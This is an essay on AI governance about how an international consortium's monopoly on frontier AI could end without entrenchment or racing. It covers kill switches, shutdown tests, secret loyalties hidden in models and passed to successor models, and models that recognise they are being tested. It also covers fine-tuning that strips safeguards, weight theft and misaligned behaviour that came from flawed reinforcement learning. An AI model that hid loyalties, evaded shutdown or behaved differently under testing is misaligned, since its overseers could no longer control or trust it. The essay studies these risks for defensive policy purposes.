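Even the Danube Commission needed sailors, judges and police officers, and couldn't have resisted a major army. A consortium with very capable AI might eventually escape these limits. It could earn money by selling AI services, replace reluctant staff with AI systems, and use the same systems to defend its computers. Members would then do little to restrain it by withholding money or recalling their experts.

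Threatening to leave an international organisation is an unreliable way to influence it. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals can hasten an organisation's death, but that the exit of a regional hegemon can lead to reform or make the organisation more resilient. The threat could be even weaker against a consortium that no longer needed its members' money or chips, because a government that left might lose its vote and gain nothing.

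*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could become a seizure of power. Someone staging a coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper identifies three main risk factors: AI systems loyal to a few leaders, secret loyalties hidden in AI systems, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help a coup succeed.

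The third would be part of a consortium's legal design, since nobody else could build comparable systems. The first could develop gradually as AI replaced staff who might have blown the whistle. A hidden loyalty could be even harder to deal with, because a model that helps train its successors might pass it on. The people voting on whether to end the monopoly could follow every rule and still have no control over the systems meant to carry out their decision.

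MacAskill and Hadshar warn of a more extreme possibility, that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. They imagine it rapidly automating more than 99 per cent of the economy and building its own army. Whether it could do this depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can go without outside help. They call the idea speculative but think nobody can rule it out.

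Having several governments in charge makes it harder for one leader to take control, but MacAskill and Hadshar point out that it may also leave fewer outsiders able to stop the project. If one country built AGI alone, others could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get access. A consortium could include the entire chip supply chain and most of the strongest armed forces, so its members have to build strong checks inside it.

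This problem is much less severe if progress is slow. A consortium that still needs thousands of human engineers, frequent chip deliveries and electricity from national grids can't ignore the governments that provide them. The treaty's drafters don't know in advance whether the consortium will depend on governments in this way, so at least some safeguards should work even if it doesn't.

### Which countermeasures would work?

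Making the monopoly lapse by default is worthwhile, but the American and Texan examples suggest that who can prevent the lapse matters most. The consortium's board should not be able to renew its own mandate. Requiring a simple majority of votes for renewal would also be a weak safeguard under Forethought's draft, because the United States would have enough votes to renew the monopoly alone.

Members could require a larger majority for each renewal. Suppose they needed a simple majority the first time, then 60 per cent, two thirds and 75 per cent. If all the equity in Forethought's draft carried votes, the United States could win the first renewal alone and the next two with the other founders. The founders would need votes from other members only for the fourth. Requiring approval from a growing number of separate governments would make renewal harder to win with one large bloc of votes.

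Requiring a larger majority for each renewal could make a long monopoly much less likely, because small drops in the chance of renewal compound. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, a monopoly with five-year terms would have a 53 per cent chance of surviving six renewals, or thirty extra years. If the chance fell by ten percentage points each time, from 90 to 40 per cent, the monopoly would have only a 6 per cent chance of lasting that long. These numbers are invented. A rich consortium might also buy the extra votes it needed with a larger share of its profits, and the rising threshold could end the monopoly after bad news about alignment, when an extension would be most justified.

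A shrinking budget would work badly for an AI consortium, though it would put steady pressure on an ordinary agency. With the sixfold yearly efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimate, a consortium that cut its computing budget by 20 per cent a year could still do the equivalent of 4.8 times as much training each year as the year before. Members would have to cut the budget by more than 80 per cent a year to stop that growth. Managers might also cut safety research first. A limit on the capability of new models, with a separate budget for safety work, would address the danger more directly.

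Shared control of the models and data centres is more promising. In Forethought's draft, at least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt a model, so any four could prevent it. This protects stored copies, but a running model's weights have to be available to the chips in usable form, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them or keep the model running. The data centres would therefore need chips that stop working unless the founders regularly renew their permission.

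The founders would also have access to kill switches, but a switch is useful only if the consortium can't disable it or move the work elsewhere. Members should test this by shutting down a data centre without warning, perhaps once a year. They also have to decide how many of them must agree before a switch is used. If one government is enough, it could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, but if six are required, the United States and three other founders could keep an illegal project running by refusing.

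Forethought's draft would let members constrain the AI's loyalties, for example by preventing loyalty to any single country or person. Members could extend this by training the models to stop frontier research after the expiry date unless the models received a renewal digitally signed by enough governments. That would make the AI workforce harder to use against the treaty. It would work only if alignment was reliable, and anyone able to retrain the models secretly could remove the restriction.

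*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a further check, though for a US government project. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems may do. The project would also prepare for the possibility that insiders try to seize power. A consortium could give its members' representatives similar authority, but they would need independent experts to explain what they were approving.

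If research continued outside the consortium, outsiders could check the consortium's claims and take over its work. Universities and companies could study older frontier models in secure facilities, and consortium researchers could return to outside jobs after fixed terms instead of facing lifelong non-compete clauses. However, the same skills would help outsiders break the ban. Outside research on testing and alignment is easier to justify than outside research on making models more capable.

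Naming a successor in advance removes the excuse that nobody else can do the work. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found that in 21 of 26 cases where a major organisation ended, legal arrangements or assets carried over to other institutions. But a successor can also become permanent. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, took over from the International Refugee Organization with a mandate of only three years. The General Assembly kept renewing it and removed the time limit in 2003. A treaty should therefore list the powers that the successor may not inherit, starting with the exclusive right to develop frontier AI.

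Most of these measures assume that the consortium still needs its members, as the next table shows.

| Countermeasure | If the consortium no longer needs its members |
|---|---|
| Lapse by default | It makes continued operation illegal, but nobody may be able to enforce the law |
| Rising majorities | The consortium can ignore a lost vote |
| Declining budget | It fails if the consortium has its own income and enough chips |
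| Shared weights and off switches | They may still work if members control the hardware and the consortium has no secret copies |
| Outside research capacity | It helps only if outsiders have systems strong enough to resist |
| Named successor | It fails unless the successor already controls some of the chips or models |

Shared control therefore has the best chance of surviving, followed by outside capacity. But both must be in place before the consortium becomes independent, because members could hardly force it to accept new off switches afterwards.

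This is a serious problem for MacAskill's timetable, which allows up to five years after AGI to agree on definitive arrangements. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the members might begin the most important negotiation after losing their ability to enforce the result. Ending the monopoly earlier would avoid this, but it would also remove the breathing space that MacAskill wants during an intelligence explosion, when the monopoly might be most useful.

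A reasonable compromise would be to let the consortium advance only while its members can control it. Before training a substantially more capable model, it would have to pass an unannounced shutdown test and show that its members could still replace its leaders. If it failed, development would stop until the members had fixed the problem. The pause might let a rival that was breaking the ban gain ground, so members would also need good evidence of how close that rival was.

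## Preventing racing, defection and leaks before the end

Suppose the safeguards against entrenchment work, and every government believes that the ban on outsiders will end on 1 January 2040. Each government then has a reason to break the ban before that date.

### Why a known end date weakens cooperation

Game theorists study this problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means obeying the ban and defecting means secretly working on frontier AI. A player gets *T* (the temptation) for defecting while the other cooperates, *R* (the reward) if both cooperate, *P* (the punishment) if both defect, and *S* (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

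If *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Playing repeatedly can help, because a player who defects today risks retaliation tomorrow. But suppose both players know that the game lasts ten rounds. Both defect in round 10, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Both can predict this in round 9, and since nothing they do then will change round 10, they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round.

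An uncertain end removes the starting point for that argument, because the players never know that they are in the last round. Let δ be the chance of another round multiplied by a discount factor, which measures how much a player values next round's payoff compared with this round's. Suppose each player will defect forever once the other has defected. A player who always cooperates then expects

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ)

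and a player who defects now expects

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. When δ is exactly one half, both choices are worth 6. Players who care as much about the next round as about this one can therefore sustain cooperation if there is at least an even chance of another round. They may still fail to cooperate, because each will defect if it expects the other to.

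The required chance rises quickly with the temptation. The next table keeps *R* = 3 and *P* = 1 and ignores discounting.

| Temptation payoff *T* | Chance of another round needed | Average length of a game with that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 rounds |
| 10 | 78% | 4.5 rounds |
| 50 | 96% | about 25 rounds |

The formula also assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a secret project gave one state a decisive military lead, the threat of retaliation would do little to deter that state, even if the end date were uncertain.

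### How people behave in experiments

People cooperate for longer than backward induction predicts. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, had 80 students play in pairs. Some pairs knew that the game would last exactly 22 rounds, and others knew only that it would last at least 22. The rest knew that it would continue after round 22 with a probability of either 1 in 6 or 5 in 6. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.31 for this game, so the theory predicts cooperation at 5 in 6 but not at 1 in 6.

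Students who knew which round was last cooperated 42 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those with an unknown end and 60 and 61 per cent for the two groups with a random end. With only ten pairs in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. Cooperation did drop significantly in the last three rounds, but only among students who knew those rounds were the last. The probability of continuing made almost no difference, perhaps because everyone knew they would play at least 22 rounds.

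Experience makes people defect earlier. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and added a new one. In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, changing partners between games. Most learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect. The best reply to somebody who plans to defect in round 5 is to defect in round 4, so as players gained experience they worked through backward induction one step at a time.

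Players began defecting earlier as they gained experience, but the change was slow. In the eight-round version with the smaller temptation to defect, cooperation held for about six rounds in the early games and four or five in the later ones. First-round cooperation rose to almost 90 per cent and was still not falling in the thirtieth game.

Embrey and colleagues also compared a longer game with a large temptation to defect and a shorter game with a small one, choosing the payoffs so that cooperation was equally attractive in both. Players cooperated in the first round about equally often in the two games. This suggests longer games encourage cooperation because players have more to lose, not because they find it hard to think that many rounds ahead.

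Governments have far more at stake than the students in these experiments and employ people to plan years ahead, so they might not need thirty attempts to learn when to defect. But they can also talk to one another and send inspectors, which could help them keep cooperating. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that a known end date would damage cooperation mostly in the final stretch, rather than ruin it from the beginning.

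### Eighteen months before opening day

For frontier AI, the length of that stretch depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a computing cluster and six months to train a frontier model on it. To have a model ready on 1 January 2040, it must start building by July 2038. A five-year monopoly ending that day in 2040 would restrain the state for only three and a half years. If its rivals expect this, they may start in June 2038, and the state may respond by starting even earlier.

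Building the cluster might be legal, since a ban on large training runs does not necessarily cover construction. A law-abiding state could finish its cluster in 2039 and wait until the ban ends to train on it, but its breakout time would already have fallen from 18 months to six. If inspectors and governments needed eight months to find and stop a violation, as in the earlier example of hidden chips, the cluster would turn a ten-month margin into a two-month shortfall. Inspectors stationed at a declared cluster could react much faster, so the danger depends on whether the treaty gives them access before the chips arrive.

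The consortium would also face a last period before its monopoly ended. Its managers might hurry to train a much more capable model while they still had no legal competitors, and its members might stop paying for safety research that would soon benefit new competitors.

### The naval treaties that ended in 1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their fleets of battleships and aircraft carriers and agreed to stop building most new battleships for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. It also limited the smaller warships of the United States, Britain and Japan.

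Most of the London treaty expired on 31 December 1936. The Washington treaty was to continue after that date unless a member gave two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934.

Japan had already begun to prepare. In the autumn of 1934 its navy started work on what became the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as large as the treaties allowed. It had also designed cruisers that it could later fit with bigger guns, and support ships that it could convert into aircraft carriers. Britain prepared as well, and began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties ended.

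The British date is strong evidence that the treaties had held construction back and that their end determined when it resumed. It is much weaker evidence that the end date caused the rivalry. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its navy resented having a smaller quota than the British and American navies. Britain was also worried about Germany, which had never joined the Washington treaty and was rearming. A treaty with no end date might have delayed the new battleships, but Japan would probably still have left it or cheated. The end date gave Japan a convenient and lawful time to leave, and gave every navy a deadline to prepare for.

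### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, a date both governments had known since they used its only permitted extension in 2021. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* gives its main limits as 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side.

The treaty was in trouble long before then. Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed out in remarks quoted by NIPP (2026). In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the central limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond before the treaty expired, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*.

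The United States made some preparations. In August 2024, 18 months before the treaty expired, the US Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear weapons to some of its B-52 bombers would cost $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). After the treaty expired, the Air Force said it was ready to make all 76 B-52s nuclear-capable, including 30 that were not, and to load more warheads onto its 400 land-based missiles (TWZ, *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*).

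It had apparently not received the order by July. Russia's envoy in Geneva said that month that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). The envoy blamed the United States for the treaty's end, so had little reason to understate an American build-up.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding between the United States and Russia that neither would do anything drastic for six months. That period ended in August with no dialogue under way (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

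So far the end date has led to preparations but no obvious rush to deploy more weapons, though ten months is too short to rule out a build-up. CSIS calls arms control "a product of its time", and relations between the two countries had collapsed well before 2026. If a build-up follows, the expiry will have made it legal, but the hostility behind it will predate the expiry.

A battleship took about four years to build, so navies had to start designing early. The United States and Russia, by contrast, have spare warheads in storage that they can load after the limits end, so neither needed to break New START first, and the risk comes afterwards. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead in loading warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. An AI treaty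 that banned building clusters would put states under pressure to start early, as the navies were. One that let states stockpile chips would be closer to New START, with less reason to cheat early but a much faster race once the ban ended.

### Endings that nobody plans

The monopoly might not survive until its end date. A member could withdraw, as the United States did from the Iran nuclear deal. It could ignore any duty to disarm before leaving, such as the one in MIRI's draft, and might keep any of the consortium's chips on its soil.

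Someone could also steal the model weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive or take a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give its data centres so little outgoing bandwidth that sending the weights out would take decades. For a one-terabyte model to take even 20 years to send, the limit would have to be about 13 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of an early-1990s modem. That might be enough for a sealed research site, but a consortium could not sell AI services to the world over such a slow connection.

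Nobody can recall leaked model weights, because anyone who has them can make more copies. When American teams flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994, Kazakhstan no longer had that uranium. But a thief who returns a stolen model may have kept copies, and no inspector can prove otherwise. Meta's first LLaMA model was circulating on file-sharing networks in March 2023, about a week after the company announced that only approved researchers would get access.

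The thief can also use the model to help build a better one. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* forecasts only two months between AI that outperforms the top human experts and superintelligence. After a leak, governments could still try to keep the thief from getting enough chips to run the model at scale, but the thief would need fewer chips as algorithms improved.

Departing staff can spread knowledge even if they take no files. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment consortium owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A known end date would make such losses more likely, because a researcher's knowledge would be worth most to future competitors in the months before the market opened.

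Research secrecy would reduce the damage but also limit what the wider world learns. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that covert projects could use 38 per cent of all AI progress if companies published their algorithms, and 7 per cent under the strictest secrecy. The share of information relevant to safety decisions that reaches the wider world would fall from about 90 per cent to essentially none.

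Rivals might also attack one another's facilities. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". It could protect a consortium from a cheat, but a member that believed another was about to seize control of the consortium might attack first and destroy it.

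### How likely is collapse?

*Deal Decline*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, estimates how long an international slowdown would last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that the supplement gives about a 50 per cent chance of the deal breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. The post puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at around 20 per cent, and describes breakdown as the larger and more neglected risk.

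If the risk of an agreement failing is the same every year, a 50 per cent chance of failure over ten years means about 6.7 per cent a year. The agreement would then have a 71 per cent chance of surviving five years and a 25 per cent chance of surviving twenty. In the table of payoffs, a 93.3 per cent chance of lasting another year is enough for cooperation when the temptation is 5 or 10, but not when it is 50.

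The estimate is one forecaster's judgement about a deal between the United States and China, and a consortium could do better or worse. Pooling research would make it harder for a member to leave with a complete programme, but it would also create a single project worth seizing. Even if the risk were half the estimate, it would be unwise to write a treaty that works only if the monopoly lasts until its planned end.

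The risk of collapse also changes the earlier calculation about waiting. In that invented example, waiting from year 10 to year 15 halved the risk of catastrophe from 6 to 3 per cent. If the monopoly has a 29 per cent chance of collapsing during those five years, waiting is worthwhile only if a collapse would carry less than about a 13 per cent risk of catastrophe, even ignoring the monopoly's other dangers. A sudden race between frightened governments could easily carry a higher risk than that. Plan A reaches a similar conclusion about a long pause, preferring that the race resume "sooner under good conditions".

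A collapse becomes more dangerous as the stock of chips grows. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that Plan A would hold back software while the world's computing capacity grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that assumption, Davidson calculates that an explosion would be 25 times faster if it started in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it started in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

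Plan A proposes making the chips easy to destroy. America's new data centres would be in Mongolia, within quick reach of China, and China's would be in Canada, within quick reach of America. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its own data centres to keep the other from capturing them. Both would be left with a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", divided roughly as the world's chips were before the deal.

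Davidson doubts that governments would punish cheating by destroying data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return, and the Americans might already have copied their improved model elsewhere. China might prefer to keep its chips and race. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear strikes would here prevent the punishment that the plan needs. Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips at first, because governments would find it much easier to add chips later than to destroy them. A consortium could follow that advice, though its safety researchers would have less computing power.

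### Which remedies would help?

The most direct remedy in theory is to make the end date uncertain. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. A treaty could, for instance, hold an annual lottery after year five, with a 20 per cent chance each time of ending the ban. But no sensible government would let a lottery decide when to end the ban, and states might keep computing clusters ready all the time in case it did.

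An end that depends on conditions is easier to defend, but governments can see it coming. Once four of five conditions are met and the fifth is close, they nearly know the date. Short notice does not solve this. If the ban ended 90 days after a panel's finding, a state that needed 12 months to build a cluster would be far behind any state that had taken the risk of starting early. Longer notice is fairer, provided that nobody may use the notice period to get ahead.

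That requires limits on preparation, for which patent law offers a model. Since 1984, American law has allowed makers of generic drugs to develop and test their versions before a patent expires, so they can sell them soon afterwards. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel accepted a similar Canadian rule but rejected another that let companies stockpile drugs during the patent's last six months. An AI treaty could likewise let future developers hire staff, construct secure buildings and practise with small models, but forbid them to install large numbers of chips before a common date. Japan's convertible cruisers are a warning that states will design permitted equipment for forbidden uses, so inspectors would need to see the plans as well as the sites.

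Equal starting positions would reduce the fear of losing the race on its first day. The members could release chips to every licensed developer at the same time and share the same safety methods with all of them. The leading countries would object. Davidson worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States, which would leave China much stronger if the deal collapsed. Close rivals can also overtake each other more quickly, as in Gan's model. A negotiated ratio, like the one for Plan A's cold storage, may be more acceptable than equality, though the Japanese navy's resentment of its ratio shows how such a limit can eventually break a treaty.

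Guaranteed access afterwards could do more, because it reduces the temptation to defect. If every state that obeyed the ban got supervised use of the consortium's best models on opening day, and any state caught training early lost it, having its own model a few months sooner would be worth less to a state. If this lowered *T* from 5 to 3.5, cooperation could hold with only a 20 per cent chance of another round. If it lowered *T* below 3, obeying would be the best reply to a rival who obeyed, even in the last round, so backward induction would no longer rule out cooperation. The players would still have to trust each other to obey, as in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt.

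The guarantee of access has to survive the end of the monopoly, when the consortium may no longer care about keeping its promises. Several members should therefore be able to provide access before the monopoly's last phase begins, for instance by running copies of the models in their own secured data centres. That creates more places where somebody could steal the weights. The guarantee would also do little to restrain a government that wanted military superiority, since shared access cannot provide it. Against such a government, the treaty would have to rely on chip limits and on inspectors who could act before it finished training.

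## Opening frontier development in stages

The treaty's members could open frontier development in stages, starting with the steps that are easiest to reverse and learning from each before taking the next. Opening everything on a single day would give them only one chance to get the decision right, and would give every state one date to prepare for. Staging should also weaken the temptation to cheat just before the monopoly ends, because no single day would bring all the benefits.

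### From interface access to published weights

There are six natural stages. One of them involves *fine-tuning*, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task.

| Stage | What members learn | Test that opens the next stage | Does snapback still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the consortium's models through an interface | How the models behave in ordinary use and how people try to misuse them | Behaviour in real use matches the safety tests, and paid attackers cannot get past the safeguards | Yes, within minutes |
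| Outside researchers work inside the consortium | Whether other people can use the alignment method | Visiting teams train safe models from written instructions alone | Partly, because visitors keep what they have learned |
| Licensed companies fine-tune models on the consortium's computers | Whether models stay safe after other people change them | Attackers cannot remove the safeguards without monitors noticing | Yes, because the consortium can delete the changed models |
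| Licensed companies run copies of the weights at their own secure sites | Whether other organisations can protect weights | Hired attackers fail to steal a dummy model, and shutdown drills succeed | Only if nobody has made a secret copy |
| Licensed developers train their own models below a rising threshold | Whether the method survives competition | Several developers' models pass their safety cases, and inspectors can still stop a violation in time | It can stop training but cannot remove skills |
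| Anyone may download the weights | What people do with a model whose safeguards they can strip out | None | No |

Interface access would give the consortium the records of ordinary use that an isolated laboratory lacks. It would also let outsiders gain some of the model's capability by training their own models on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil. Closing the interface would not remove capability that outsiders had already gained, so the consortium should limit how much any one user can ask.

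The order in the table is imperfect, because hosting researchers is in one respect harder to reverse than licensing fine-tuning. A visiting researcher who learns how to train a frontier model cannot unlearn it. The consortium could first host researchers who only test models, and later host others who take part in training.

The consortium should set a demanding test for letting outsiders fine-tune its models. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. If outsiders could still remove safeguards from the consortium's models this easily, it should not go beyond interface access.

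The largest change comes when copies of the weights leave the consortium, because it can then no longer withdraw access through its own computers and must rely on the honesty of licensees and the skill of inspectors. An expert panel's approval might be enough for the earlier stages, but members should also require a vote before they allow copies elsewhere.

Members could run the sequence separately for each level of capability. They might publish the weights of an eight-year-old model while offering the newest one only through an interface. When testing whether the old model can be published, they should assume that people will remove its safeguards and connect it to better tools than its developers had.

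### How biologists relaxed the limits on recombinant DNA

Governments have opened restricted technologies in steps before, including civilian nuclear power in the United States. The best example of people relaxing a restriction because of experiments comes from biology.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, known as *recombinant DNA*, inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had evidence of harm, but researchers appear to have complied.

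About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, put this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that had at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. The NIH banned a few experiments entirely, including any release into the environment.

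Several findings then made the original fear less plausible:

- Volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it survived poorly in their guts. Specialists who reviewed this and other evidence at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic disease.
- Also in 1977, researchers discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot process. A bacterium with a raw animal gene would therefore often fail to make the animal's protein.
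- Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested something close to the worst case. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Some forms of the copied DNA could still infect mice by injection, and critics thought officials were too quick to call the results reassuring.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most work with K-12 needed little or no special containment. It was much slower to allow releases outdoors. The first authorised American field trial of genetically engineered bacteria took place in 1987.

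A consortium could copy two features of this history. Researchers turned a vague fear into specific, testable claims, and the NIH kept its rules for irreversible releases strict long after it had relaxed its rules for laboratories.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. K-12 stayed essentially the same while scientists studied it, whereas each new frontier model may behave differently from the last. Unlike bacteria, a model may recognise that it is being tested. AI developers have no equivalent of a strain that dies outside the laboratory. The biologists were worrying about a harm that had never happened, while AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

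The people who relaxed the rules also had an interest in doing so. The NIH funded the work it regulated, scientists wanted to resume their experiments, and by 1978 the company Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria. The decision to relax the rules has held up well, but because the danger turned out to be small, the episode cannot show whether the same process would have caught a large one.

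### Speed limits and waiting periods

The AI industry began discussing similar gates in the second half of 2026. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The proposals that followed were designed for many competing developers, whose main problem is that a cautious company falls behind its rivals. A consortium would not face that problem until it licensed some rivals.

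Amodei proposed three steps in September. The first was embedded evaluators, and the others were agreed limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI systems would be hardest. This ranking suggests that members of a consortium could agree on the gate for interface access well before they agreed on one for independent training.

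*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined legislation that would include such a speed limit. Anthropic is already trying a short version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

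Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that rapid self-improvement might run through six more generations of Claude. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total, waits of 90 days at most 18 months, and waits of nine months at most four and a half years.

A wait also has to be long enough for problems to appear. Suppose that serious problems take six months to surface on average, and that each one still hidden is equally likely to surface on any given day. About 7 per cent would surface within 14 days, 39 per cent within 90 days, 78 per cent within nine months and 86 per cent within a year. Deliberate testing should find many of them sooner, so the figures for the short waits are probably too low. Still, a consortium could tolerate a wait closer to a year.

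### What should the gates measure?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If that is right, solving alignment would not justify removing every limit, and licensed developers would still need one after the monopoly ended.

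OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company does not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

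OpenAI's main suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the average of −ln *p*, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. *L* is also called the *pretraining loss*, because developers measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, comes afterwards.

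Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December but described three drawbacks of using perplexity in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) (details in 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). One is that perplexity misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

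Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much capability would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Among models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models followed the same pattern, two years under a fixed cap would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov is unsure that they would, since developers who could not improve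 pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

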